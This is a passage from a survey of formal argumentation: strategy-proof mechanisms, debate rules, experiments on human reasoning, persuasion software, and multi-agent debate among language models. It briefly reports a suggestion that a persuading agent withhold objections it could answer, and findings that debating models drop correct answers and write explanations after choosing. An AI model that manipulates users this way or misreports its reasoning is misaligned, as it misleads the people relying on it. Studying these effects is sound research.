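Rahwan and Larson assume that agents can hide arguments but not invent them, because an outside verifier detects invented arguments and excludes the agents responsible. Whether agents benefit from hiding arguments depends on what they want. In the later paper with Tohmé, each agent wants one argument, its focal argument, to be accepted and doesn't care what happens to the rest.

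Let *A*ᵢ be the arguments of agent *i*, *a*ᵢ its focal argument, and GE(*X*) the grounded extension when the submitted arguments are *X*. The mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if the following holds for every agent *i*, every subset *S* of *A*ᵢ and every set *R* that the others might submit:

if *a*ᵢ is not in GE(*A*ᵢ ∪ *R*), then *a*ᵢ is not in GE((*A*ᵢ \ *S*) ∪ *R*).

In words, withholding arguments never turns a loss into a win. This condition is exact, but it nearly restates the definition, and a designer would have to check every possible combination of submissions. Rahwan and colleagues therefore give a simpler sufficient condition. Disclosure is the best strategy if none of an agent's own arguments directly or indirectly defeats its focal argument. One argument indirectly defeats another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. Upper fails this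 test because *D* attacks *C*, *C* attacks *B*, and *B* attacks *A*, which is a path of three attacks.

The simpler condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose Upper also has an argument *E*, which says that a second gauge shows the same reading, so the notice is no reason to distrust the first gauge. *E* has no attackers and defeats *B*. *D* still indirectly defeats *A*, but Upper's claim now succeeds whether or not Upper reveals *D*, so Upper gains nothing by hiding it.

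This example also casts doubt on part of Rahwan and Larson's 2008 result. They assumed that each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, and concluded that the mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if no agent has arguments that directly or indirectly defeat one another. The "if" part holds, but the "only if" part seems too strong as stated. Its proof relies on a single framework in which an agent benefits from hiding an argument. With *E*, full disclosure gets all three of Upper's arguments accepted, its best possible outcome, even though one indirectly defeats another.

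If agents can also invent arguments, Rahwan and colleagues add the condition that no argument an agent lacks would directly or indirectly defend its focal argument. Few real disputes would meet this condition. In the flood example, *C* defends Upper's claim, so if Depot said nothing, Upper could gain by inventing the crew's visit. Maher calls the conditions for strategy-proofness very constraining.

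### A listener who hears only two arguments

Even agents with nothing to hide may not have time to say everything. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models two debaters arguing before a listener who has to choose between two outcomes. Each of five aspects of the situation supports one outcome, and the correct outcome is the one that most of them support. Both debaters know all five aspects, while the listener knows none. A debater can reveal only aspects in its own favour and cannot lie. The listener hears only two arguments in total.

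Each of the five aspects can favor either side, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible cases. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rules that give the wrong verdict in the fewest of these cases.

| Form of debate | Example of a best rule | Wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One debater gives two arguments | It wins if both aspects come from {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5} | 4 |
| Both give one argument at the same time | With the aspects in a circle, the second debater wins if its aspect is next to the first debater's | 5 on average |
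| One gives an argument and the other replies | The rule in the next table | 3 |

The details matter a good deal. If the listener accepted any two arguments from a single debater, there would be 10 wrong verdicts instead of 4. In the best rule for a debate with a reply, the second debater wins only by answering with particular aspects:

| First debater's aspect | Replies that win |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 |
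| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Aspects 2 and 3 carry the same weight, but only aspect 2 is a winning reply to aspect 1. If the second debater replies with aspect 3, the listener can infer that aspect 2 favours the first debater, because the second debater would otherwise have used it. The first debater then has at least two aspects in its favour and needs only one of the remaining two for a majority, so it has a 75% chance of being right. If the reply is aspect 2, that chance is only 20%, because the listener can also infer that the first debater had no stronger argument to open with.

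Who speaks first can also matter in a debate like this. The second table contains eight winning replies, but five aspects form ten pairs, so in some pairs neither aspect is a winning reply to the other. With aspects 1 and 3, for example, whichever comes first wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule has this property, which looks inconsistent if one judges each argument only by its content.

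Glazer and Rubinstein suspect that people already interpret replies in this way. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education has improved in most capital cities, after an opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok. Half of the 38 students chose Manila as the best counterexample, while Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels were each chosen by at most 21%. In another question, an opponent cites a report on Tuesday's television programmes, and 69% of 58 students preferred to reply with Wednesday's report rather than Thursday's. Skipping Wednesday looks like an admission that Wednesday's report would not help their case. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein observe more generally that debaters often mean more than they literally say.

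But the best rule would be hard to use with people because it refers to individual aspects by number, while people seem to rely on simple relations such as being in the same region. A rule that required the second debater to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East, would produce seven wrong verdicts. A rule that required a single debater to name two cities from the same group would produce only four.

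The error counts also depend on what the debaters are allowed to do. If the first debater could list three aspects without proving any of them, and the second would win by proving that one of the three was in its own favour, there would be no wrong verdicts, although the listener would check only one aspect. All these results assume that the debaters know the facts and can reveal only true ones, so the rules can be judged by the third standard, truth, and not just by what the debaters believe.

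### Whether more argument leads to the truth

Scientists don't have two debaters who already know the answer. McBurney and Parsons (2000), in *Risk Agoras*, describe a system for debating whether a chemical causes cancer, in which any number of participants can contribute evidence and even dispute the rules of inference. The system records the state of the debate by giving each claim a status:

| Status | Condition |
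| --- | --- |
| Open | Nobody has given an argument for the claim |
| Supported | Somebody has given an argument for it |
| Plausible | The argument is also consistent |
| Probable | In addition, nobody has argued for the opposite claim |
| Confirmed | In addition, nobody has argued against any of the premises |

(Logical truths have their own status, Certain.) McBurney and Parsons assign these statuses on behalf of Nature, which they treat as a participant that can speak only through the others.

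In their example, the claim is that a chemical causes cancer in humans. One participant argues that it causes cancer in rats, and that whatever causes cancer in an animal also causes it in humans. The claim goes straight from Open to Confirmed because nobody has objected yet. Another participant replies that the human body produces the chemical naturally and that such chemicals don't cause cancer, and the claim drops to Plausible. A third points out that rats also produce it naturally and still get cancer from it. This is a good answer to the objection, but the claim stays at Plausible.

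McBurney and Parsons prove that a claim counts as accepted by the scientific community exactly when there is a consistent argument for it and no argument against that argument, provided that participants eventually assert every argument there is. The result follows almost directly from the definitions. They say that even if there is a truth beyond what the community accepts, science has no privileged access to it.

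Complete disclosure isn't enough for the debate to converge on the truth. The evidence would also eventually have to produce a successful objection to every false claim, and bad objections to true claims would have to lose their force. Under the Agora's rules, a claim's status depends only on whether somebody has objected to it, even if the objection has since been defeated, so one poor objection can permanently keep a true claim from being Confirmed. Using the grounded extension would fix this in the example, because the evidence about rats would defeat the objection and reinstate the original argument.

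Gregor Betz's *Debate Dynamics* (2013) uses computer simulations to study whether controversy brings people closer to the truth. Each simulated participant takes a position by judging every sentence under discussion true or false. Participants introduce deductively valid arguments that connect these sentences, and revise their positions when an argument shows those positions to be inconsistent. Betz found that positions tend to move towards the truth as arguments accumulate.

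For example, suppose a dialogue concerns three sentences: the gauge reads four metres, the gauge is working, and the river will flood. Each can be accepted or rejected, so there are eight possible positions. A valid argument from the first two sentences to the third rules out the position that accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. It can't rule out the correct position, because a valid argument never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. More valid arguments can therefore eliminate only false positions. But until there are enough arguments, several false positions remain consistent, and the participants may agree on one of them.

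The outcome also depends on whether the participants are willing to give up any sentence that turns out to be false. Suppose the gauge reads four metres but is broken, and the river won't flood. If everyone treats it as settled that the gauge reads four metres and works, valid reasoning leaves them all with only the false conclusion that the river will flood.

No protocol can prevent this by its rules alone. The agents could hold exactly the same beliefs, including that the gauge works, whether it works or is broken. Since their moves depend on their beliefs, the rules and what they have heard, the same dialogue could take place in either case and end with the same flood warning. If the gauge is broken, the warning may be false, and nothing in the dialogue would reveal it. The agents can discover the error only through new information from outside, such as a reading from a second gauge or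 a report from a new participant who has seen the broken one.

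## Whether people reason as the formal semantics says

Designers want many of these systems to argue with people as well as with other software. Caminada's medical program, for instance, would defend its advice to a doctor. If people don't accept the arguments that count as acceptable under the formal semantics, the program could win that exchange by the rules of an argument game without convincing the doctor.

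Dung wrote that formal argumentation "captures naturally the way humans argue". According to *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation* (2017), researchers often use this claim to justify their work, but experiments testing it have been far from conclusive.

In most of these experiments, people read a few conflicting arguments and judge which to accept. The semantics can predict their answers only if participants see the same attacks between arguments as the experimenter and then evaluate the arguments according to the semantics. When the prediction fails, the mismatch could come from either step.

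### Confidence that only partly returns

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, ran the first experiment of this kind. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and showed them sets of arguments like this one:

- *A*: The battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt.
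- *B*: Somebody changed the battery today, so it is working.
- *C*: The garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

*C* attacks *B*, and *B* attacks *A*, so every standard semantics accepts *A* and *C*. The participants rated the conclusion of *A* from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The averages over six such sets were:

| Arguments shown | Confidence in the conclusion of *A* |
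| --- | --- |
| *A* | 5.9 |
| *A* and *B* | 4.0 |
| *A*, *B* and *C* | 5.2 |

A rating of 4 means "as false as true", so *B* roughly cancelled *A*. *C* then restored nearly two-thirds of the lost confidence. This supports reinstatement, but a semantics that only labels arguments as accepted, rejected or undecided can't represent the difference between 5.9 and 5.2.

A second study, with 47 people, compared this pattern with floating reinstatement, in which two arguments attack *B* and also attack each other. In one example, *B* depends on Cody being a bird, and the two attacking arguments are that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. The grounded extension is empty, but every preferred extension contains *A*, because Cody is not a bird in either case. Participants' confidence in *A* recovered about as well as with a single defender, which favours the preferred semantics over the grounded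 semantics.

In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the first study online with 130 volunteers. Among the 103 who finished, average confidence in *A* was 5.61 when it was presented alone and 5.21 after all three arguments, so the partial recovery seems real.

Its cause is less clear. Rahwan and colleagues suggested that participants suppress their own objections for the sake of the experiment until the experimenter raises one. If so, showing all three arguments at once might prevent the loss of confidence, but a second group who saw them that way gave an average rating of only 5.12. A third group first read general statements, such as that nobody can change a car's battery when the garage is closed. Their ratings were higher before and after the objection, perhaps because the statements supplied the rules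 behind *A* and *C*, but their confidence still didn't recover fully.

### Seeing different attacks

Another explanation is that readers see the attacks as mutual. The conclusion of *C* is that nobody changed the battery, and a premise of *B* is that somebody did, so the contradiction counts against *C* as much as against *B*.

Cramer and Guillaume, in *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, tested how people read such conflicts. They asked 27 students to judge pairs of arguments and 14 experts in formal argumentation to mark which arguments attacked which. For conflicts between a conclusion and a premise, mostly from Rahwan and colleagues' materials, the answers were:

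| | Students | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each argument attacks the other | 69% | 52% |
| One-way attack, as intended | 16% | 42% |

If *A* and *B* attack each other, and *B* and *C* attack each other, the preferred extensions are {*A*, *C*} and {*B*}, and the grounded extension is empty. Someone who reads the example this way has good reason to trust *A* less than when it stood alone. The partial recovery may therefore be consistent with the semantics.

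People do recognise some attacks as one-way. When one argument said that the other's source was untrustworthy, the attack went only in the intended direction in 77% of the students' judgements and 65% of the experts'.

Longer dialogues leave more room for disagreement. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, recruited 69 people online to judge two dialogues about flu vaccines, and collected 40 sets of answers for each. At each of a dialogue's five steps, participants rated their agreement with every statement, explained their ratings, and said whether later statements were reasons for or against earlier ones.

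In the first dialogue, no more than half of the 40 participants saw all the intended attacks at any step, and only 30% did at the last. Only seven saw them all at every step. The dialogue opens with the claim that hospital staff don't need flu shots. The other speaker replies that staff are exposed to the virus a lot, so shots would be good for them. Eighteen participants took this reply as an attack on the claim, and 18 took it as support.

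Polberg and Hunter attribute that result to initial confusion about the task, since most participants later treated the reply as an attack. Participants usually recognised that two statements were connected, but had more trouble saying how. The figures probably understate how well people follow an ordinary argument.

Participants also saw some statements as supporting others, whereas Dung's frameworks represent only attacks. Those who gave the most common set of answers treated "the vaccine causes flu" as supporting "a mask is enough protection". Both statements count against vaccination, though neither is evidence for the other.

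### The same logic on different subjects

In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren tested a system by Prakken and Sartor that can also represent arguments about which source to prefer. Each of 161 online participants read one of eight short texts. In the basic texts, two speakers disagree and there is a reason to trust the second more, so the system accepts the second speaker's argument. The extended texts add information that makes the first speaker's argument viable again, and the system then leaves the matter undecided.

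| Subject | Sided with the second speaker (basic text) | Undecided (extended text) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather forecast | 50% | 63% |
| Political debate | 63% | 68% |
| Used car | 68% | 52% |
| Romance | 69% | 16% |

Most answers matched the predictions, but the subject of the text also affected them. The basic texts about weather, cars and romance had the same logical form, yet 45% of readers were undecided about the weather. Many of them gave reasons specific to weather, for example that forecasts are notoriously inaccurate. In the extended romance text, 48% sided with the first speaker, but that text also had a different logical form from the others, so the subject may not be the only cause.

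Most readers of the basic romance text sided with the second speaker, as predicted, but their median agreement that this speaker was more trustworthy was only 2 out of 7, compared with 6.5 for the car text. In the formal system, the preference for the more trustworthy speaker decides the outcome. Many readers seem to have reached the predicted answer for some other reason, so a match between people's conclusions and a semantics is weak evidence that they reason as it describes.

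### Which semantics predicts best

Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, asked 130 students to accept, reject or leave undecided each argument in a set. They used only arguments whose attacks people in earlier tests had mostly interpreted as intended. The students first answered alone, then discussed the arguments in small groups, a method that had improved performance on other reasoning tasks, and then gave final individual answers.

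Sixty of the students judged cases of floating reinstatement. On the arguments where the two semantics disagree, the preferred semantics predicted every answer about scientific sources and the grounded semantics predicted none. For news reports, the preferred semantics predicted 67.5% of the answers and the grounded semantics 27.5%. The news arguments involved a claim that Donald Trump had shot a lion, which some students may have rejected as implausible regardless of the other arguments.

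Twenty-five students judged the remaining set, in which three arguments attacked one another in a circle. Each of the three also attacked *B*, which attacked *A*. Neither the grounded nor the preferred semantics accepts any of these arguments, because no argument in the circle can defend itself consistently. The CF2 semantics doesn't require self-defence. It works through a framework one group of interconnected arguments at a time, picking a conflict-free set that can't be extended within the group and discarding any arguments in later groups that the chosen ones attack. In this case it can pick any one argument from the circle, and each of them defeats *B*, so *A* is always accepted.

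CF2 correctly predicted 56% of the answers about *A* and *B*, and the other two semantics 12%. The remaining 32% fitted none of them.

To reduce the influence of outside knowledge, Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, invented an island whose inhabitants give directions to buried treasure and call one another untrustworthy. Sixty-one students judged arguments from 12 frameworks containing 60 arguments in total. They could see a diagram of the attacks and again discussed the arguments in groups.

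| Semantics | Correct predictions, all 61 students | Correct predictions, selected 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| Grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |

Three other semantics did worse than CF2 in both groups.

The grounded semantics may have done well overall because some students took a shortcut. It leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who always ticked "undecided" would agree with it 80% of the time. Cramer and Guillaume therefore looked separately at 27 students whose answers were mostly coherent and departed from the grounded semantics in a coherent way at least once. Selecting students this way disadvantages the grounded semantics, but it doesn't obviously explain why CF2 also beat the preferred semantics.

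Both studies report only the answers students gave after discussion, so they can't show whether discussion changed which semantics best predicted the answers. Rahwan and colleagues' participants worked alone, and their answers also fit the preferred semantics better than the grounded semantics in floating reinstatement.

CF2 did poorly on one framework, which contained a circle of six arguments. In *SCF2*, Cramer and van der Torre (2019) used experimental findings and formal principles to motivate a new semantics, and proved that it satisfies two principles that no earlier semantics satisfied together.

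### Degrees of acceptance

Other researchers responded to the experiments by replacing the three labels with degrees. In many ranking-based semantics, an argument with no attackers ranks above any argument with attackers, even if other arguments defeat those attackers. This ranking fits the fall from 5.9 to 5.2.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues object that the experiments support only a narrow version of this principle. The participants rated one argument before and after an objection, but the principle also compares different arguments. It could rank a weak argument that nobody attacked above a strong one that survived an objection.

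Polberg and Hunter found support for two ways of using probability. One of these, the epistemic approach, assigns each argument a degree of belief, and a person believes an argument if this degree is above 0.5. They convert "agree" to 5/6 and "somewhat agree" to 4/6, so a person who moves from the first to the second loses confidence in the argument but still believes it. Various conditions can limit which beliefs a person may combine, such as rationality, which forbids believing two arguments if one attacks the other.

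The constellation approach represents uncertainty about which arguments and attacks a person recognises. For example, 18 of 40 participants saw the first reply about flu shots as an attack, which suggests a probability of 18/40 = 0.45 that a new listener would too. If the framework contains only these two statements, the opening claim is acceptable under the grounded semantics only for a listener who doesn't see the attack, which has probability 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

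Degrees can also come from an ordinary semantics. In *Enumerating Preferred Extensions*, Toniolo, Norman and Oren tested whether people find a conclusion more believable when it appears in more of the preferred extensions, and found that people tended to agree with a version of this idea.

Graded models have an advantage in such comparisons because a model that permits any number between 0 and 1 rules out fewer answers than one that permits three labels. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence for a graded model, unless the model also predicts the number.

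### Predicting and persuading

Some researchers have tried to predict what people will say without relying on the semantics. In *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, Rosenfeld and Kraus analysed more than 130 discussions and 140 questionnaires and found that argumentation theory predicted people's choice of arguments poorly. In *Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction*, they extended the work to more than 1,000 participants and used machine learning to predict people's top three arguments with up to 76% accuracy.

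Rosenfeld and Kraus also built an agent that uses such predictions to suggest arguments to people during a discussion. In trials with over 200 people, users were more satisfied with it than with agents that relied on argumentation theory, and they used its suggestions more often.

These results are weak evidence of whether people accept the arguments that a semantics accepts, because a semantics doesn't predict which acceptable argument someone will choose to make. Upper may withhold a good argument because it would help Lower. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues add that the attacks may again be ambiguous. In one example, one speaker says that an SUV is the right choice and the other says that it is too expensive. Rosenfeld and Kraus treat this as a one-way attack, but it could equally be a disagreement about whether to buy the car, in which each argument attacks the other.

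Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, describe a program that tries to change a person's mind. It keeps a graph of arguments and attacks but doesn't use a semantics to decide which arguments win. It relies instead on a model of the user, built from crowdsourced data, with two parts:

- Beliefs are how strongly the user believes each argument. A student may be reluctant to give up smoking for fear of losing weight, or for fear of gaining it, and each fear needs a different answer.
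- Concerns are what matters to the user. A fundraiser for a hospital might mention cancer research to a professor rather than hearing equipment, even if the professor believes both arguments.

The program chooses each move using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the dialogue and favours moves that tend to lead to good results. It scores those results by their effect on the user's beliefs and by how well the arguments address the user's concerns.

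In a trial with human participants, the program did better than a baseline that ignored both beliefs and concerns. This shows that the user model helped, but not how much beliefs and concerns each contributed, or whether a program based on a formal semantics would have done worse. Because reinstatement is only partial, Rahwan and colleagues suggest that an agent may do better not to raise an objection, even one it can answer. An agent meant to explain its advice honestly should probably not follow that suggestion.

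### Errors, or evidence against the theory?

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues treat the semantics as norms. On this view, Dung's theory describes the logical status of arguments, not how persuasive they are, and people who depart from it may be reasoning badly. Similarly, people are known to reason poorly about probabilities, but few would conclude from this that probability theory is wrong.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Researchers broadly agree on the rules of probability, and someone whose degrees of belief break them can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. By contrast, the many argumentation semantics give different results even in cases as simple as floating reinstatement.

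Rahwan and colleagues point out that researchers have often chosen between semantics based on their own intuitions about examples. The philosopher John Horty, for instance, argued against floating conclusions partly because most people who heard one of his examples were suspicious of it, though he admitted he had not done a formal survey. If informal reactions count as evidence, controlled experiments should too.

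The case for descriptive models is stronger for software that talks to people. Hadoux and colleagues need to know how a user is likely to respond, whether or not the response is rational. A medical program could reasonably use a semantics to decide which treatment its evidence supports and a graded model to decide how to explain the recommendation. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues accept that experiments can show people judge arguments by degrees. They also accept that a norm should use concepts people find natural, but they think choosing the norm also takes philosophical argument.

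Even if the semantics are norms, the experiments seldom show that a particular answer was an error. Polberg and Hunter found that participants drew on personal knowledge that they didn't always disclose. Suppose a reader knows that a car can keep running on a dead battery once the engine has started, and so rejects the claim that Alex's car will halt. A grounded semantics applied to everything the reader knows, including this undisclosed counterargument, might reject the claim too. An experimenter or program that has only the reader's rating can't distinguish this from a mistake without asking why.

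## Language models that argue with one another

Most of the agents described so far reason in a formal logic, using beliefs and rules that a designer has to supply. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, read and write arguments in ordinary language, so they can argue about almost anything without this preparation. They usually follow much looser rules than those of a dialogue game.

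### Multi-agent debate

The best-known arrangement is multi-agent debate, which Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. It typically works like this:

1. Several agents, often copies of one model, answer a question independently and explain their reasoning.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and explanations.
3. Each agent gives an updated answer. Du and colleagues' prompt tells it to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and to examine their solutions as well as its own.
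4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
5. The most common final answer wins.

The models don't have to defend a particular side, as they would in a debate before a judge. Du and colleagues reported better results on arithmetic and strategic reasoning, but the exchange of arguments is only one possible cause. Voting among several answers can improve accuracy without any discussion, and so can letting a model reconsider its answer.

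### How much of the gain comes from voting

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with a simple vote on the agents' first answers. They used five agents, seven sets of test questions and nine forms of debate, which differed in length and in which agents could read whose answers.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 72% | 62% |
| Best form of debate | 74% | 70% |
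| Vote without debate | 77% | 72% |

Debate added little or nothing to voting, though voting did not do best on every test. For Qwen, voting's lead came from the simple arithmetic test. On the other six tests, voting and the best form of debate both averaged about 73%.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model, which an urn can illustrate. Suppose an agent's urn has three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly with probability 3/5. It hears an answer from another agent with the same beliefs and adds a matching ball. With probability 3/5 that answer is right, and the first agent's chance of being right rises to 4/6. With probability 2/5 it is wrong, and the chance falls to 3/6. On average the chance is

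3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5,

exactly what it was before. A process whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. By contrast, if five such agents answer independently, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Once they have copied from one another, their mistakes tend to coincide and the vote helps less.

Because the agents in this model only count answers and ignore the reasons behind them, the theorem can't show that exchanging reasons is useless. It does fit the experiments, in which the agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round.

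### Abandoning correct answers

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what the other agents contribute by having five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions. When the copies disagreed on a question, each answered it again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasons.

| | First answers | Reconsidering alone | Seeing answers | Seeing answers and reasons |
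| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of individual agents on disputed questions | 36.9% | 42.2% | 44.5% | 45.9% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote on all questions | 76.2% | 77.4% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
| Tokens (word fragments) processed per question | 3,500 | 4,469 | 4,522 | 7,019 |

Reading the others' reasons improved individual agents' answers, but the majority vote was no more accurate than when the agents reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasons changed the majority's answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107.

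Hao and colleagues found that agents changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions when they reconsidered alone, so a change of mind during a debate doesn't show that an argument persuaded the agent. They also identified 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer both when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only the others' answers, but switched to one of those answers after reading the reasons. The agent corrected a mistake in 146 of these cases and gave up a correct answer in 166.

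Smaller models can do much worse. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten agents on difficult mathematics and science questions. In the worst combination of model and test, agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading the others' reasoning. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each agent reconsider its answer alone, and was no more accurate.

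Debate can lower a group's accuracy even when most of its members are copies of the stronger model. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models. After two rounds of debate, all ten groups did worse on common-sense questions than a vote on their first answers, seven did worse on general knowledge, and six did better on school mathematics. The group with two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one of Mistral-7B, the weakest model, lost accuracy on all three tests. Many of the differences were small, but on general knowledge a group with two copies of Mistral-7B fell from 40% to 28%.

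Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied when agents change their minds. They made agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning of their own. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer during debate, it already gave the new answer at this point 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. The gap was smaller for two other models. The explanation an agent then writes may often justify a choice it has already made.

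Batra and colleagues also found that debate increased the share of unanimous wrong answers by 3 to 7 percentage points compared with agents reconsidering alone. After twelve rounds, three agents together provided little more independent evidence than one. Someone who treats their agreement as three separate confirmations will therefore be too confident.

Most of these experiments used small or older models, and they don't settle how the strongest current models would behave.

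### A task on which accuracy rose sharply

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents read what each character says and work out each one's role. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth.

Each agent first assigned a role to every character. The agents then discussed the characters one at a time, and after each discussion they could revise that character's role. At the end they voted on each role separately, and a supervising model such as GPT-5 broke ties. The table gives the share of puzzles in which every role was correct.

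| Characters | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Average agent before | Average agent after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 17% | 69% | 35% | 77% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% | 27% | 56% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% | 23% | 45% |

The first votes were less accurate than the average agent, probably because weaker agents outvoted stronger ones, so voting can't explain these gains. The supervisor can't explain all of them either, since the agents' own answers also improved. But Wu and colleagues didn't test agents working through the puzzle alone, one character at a time. Working that way might have helped a good deal by itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much the arguments contributed.

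Agents that began in a correct majority almost always ended with the correct role. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the correct role in 34% of cases, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 4%. In a regression, the accuracy of the first answers best predicted final accuracy, and a second pass through the characters made no significant difference.

### What is missing compared with a dialogue game

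The table compares a typical multi-agent debate with a strict persuasion game such as Prakken's. (Older games such as Mackenzie's DC can be looser.)

| | Strict persuasion game | Typical multi-agent debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitments | A public store for each participant | Only a transcript, and an agent can drop a claim without retracting it |
| Challenges | An unanswered challenge counts against the claim | An agent can ignore a challenge at no cost |
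| Relevance | A reply must affect who is winning | No rule |
| Ending | A termination condition, such as a concession | A fixed number of rounds |
| Result | Depends on the moves or commitments | Depends on a vote |

In a multi-agent debate, even a decisive objection that nobody answers has no effect unless it changes enough votes.

More structure would not prevent every error described above. An agent in a dialogue game could still give up a correct answer under pressure by conceding. If a model often chooses its answer before it writes its reasons, a commitment store would often record reasons that did not produce the answer, though the other agents could still test them.

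### Language models under Prakken's persuasion rules

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents PERSUASIO, a platform that applies Prakken's rules to debates in ordinary English. After each turn, a language model labels every sentence as one of Prakken's six locutions. Further model calls update the speaker's commitment store and check whether a new statement repeats an old one in different words. A debater loses by conceding the other's opening claim or retracting its own. If neither has lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw.

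Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium in three versions each. In the basic version, one prompt explains the rules and the model writes its reply. The second version divides the work:

1. A protocol component looks up which locutions may answer each of the opponent's sentences.
2. A separate agent for each permitted locution writes three candidate sentences.
3. Another agent selects the most persuasive candidates.
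4. A last agent removes repetition.

The third version also retrieves examples from a database of political arguments. These nine systems and 13 computer science students held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Robinson and colleagues ranked all 22 debaters twice, once by their results under the rules and once by 9,702 judgements from online readers, who compared short excerpts.

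The readers ranked all nine systems above every student, but a student came first in the ranking by debate results, and students took five of its top ten places. The readers' two favourites, the retrieval versions of GPT-4o and Grok 3, came 13th and 14th in that ranking.

Robinson and colleagues call the second ranking "logical persuasiveness" and conclude that fluent models argue less rigorously than they appear to. The evidence is weak, because the models judged for themselves whether they had conceded or retracted. As in other games of pure persuasion, a debater could avoid losing by refusing to give in, so a low rank may reflect a willingness to concede rather than bad arguments. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the results with those of a neutral adjudicator.

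The labels were also unreliable. On 60 test sentences, the best model scored about 0.6 out of 1, mainly because it confused *why* with *question*. The prompts may have affected the arguments too, since they ranked a bare claim as more persuasive than a claim with reasons.

### Computing a verdict from the arguments

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), Freedman and colleagues use a language model to generate arguments for and against a claim, then calculate a verdict from those arguments using a formal semantics.

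Suitable semantics give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and allow arguments to support as well as attack. One of them, DF-QuAD, works like this when an argument has at most one supporter and one attacker. Let *v* be the argument's initial strength, *s* its supporter's final strength and *a* its attacker's, with 0 for a missing supporter or attacker. The argument's final strength is

*v* + (1 − *v*)(*s* − *a*) if *s* is greater than *a*, and *v* − *v*(*a* − *s*) otherwise.

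Suppose the claim that the river will flood starts at 0.5. The gauge reading supports it with strength 0.8, and the spare room in the reservoir counts against it with strength 0.6. The difference is 0.2, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and a program with a threshold of 0.5 would accept it. A user then objects, with strength 0.5, that the gauge is faulty. This lowers the gauge argument to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is 0.2 weaker than the reservoir argument. The claim therefore falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the program now rejects it.

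The user can see why the verdict changed, and the same arguments and strengths always produce the same verdict. But if the language model invents a gauge reading and gives it a high strength, that error carries through to the verdict.

Other researchers also combine language models with formal calculations. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses Dung's grounded extension. *GRASP* (2026) ranks arguments in graphs that people or language models have built, so that others can audit the result.

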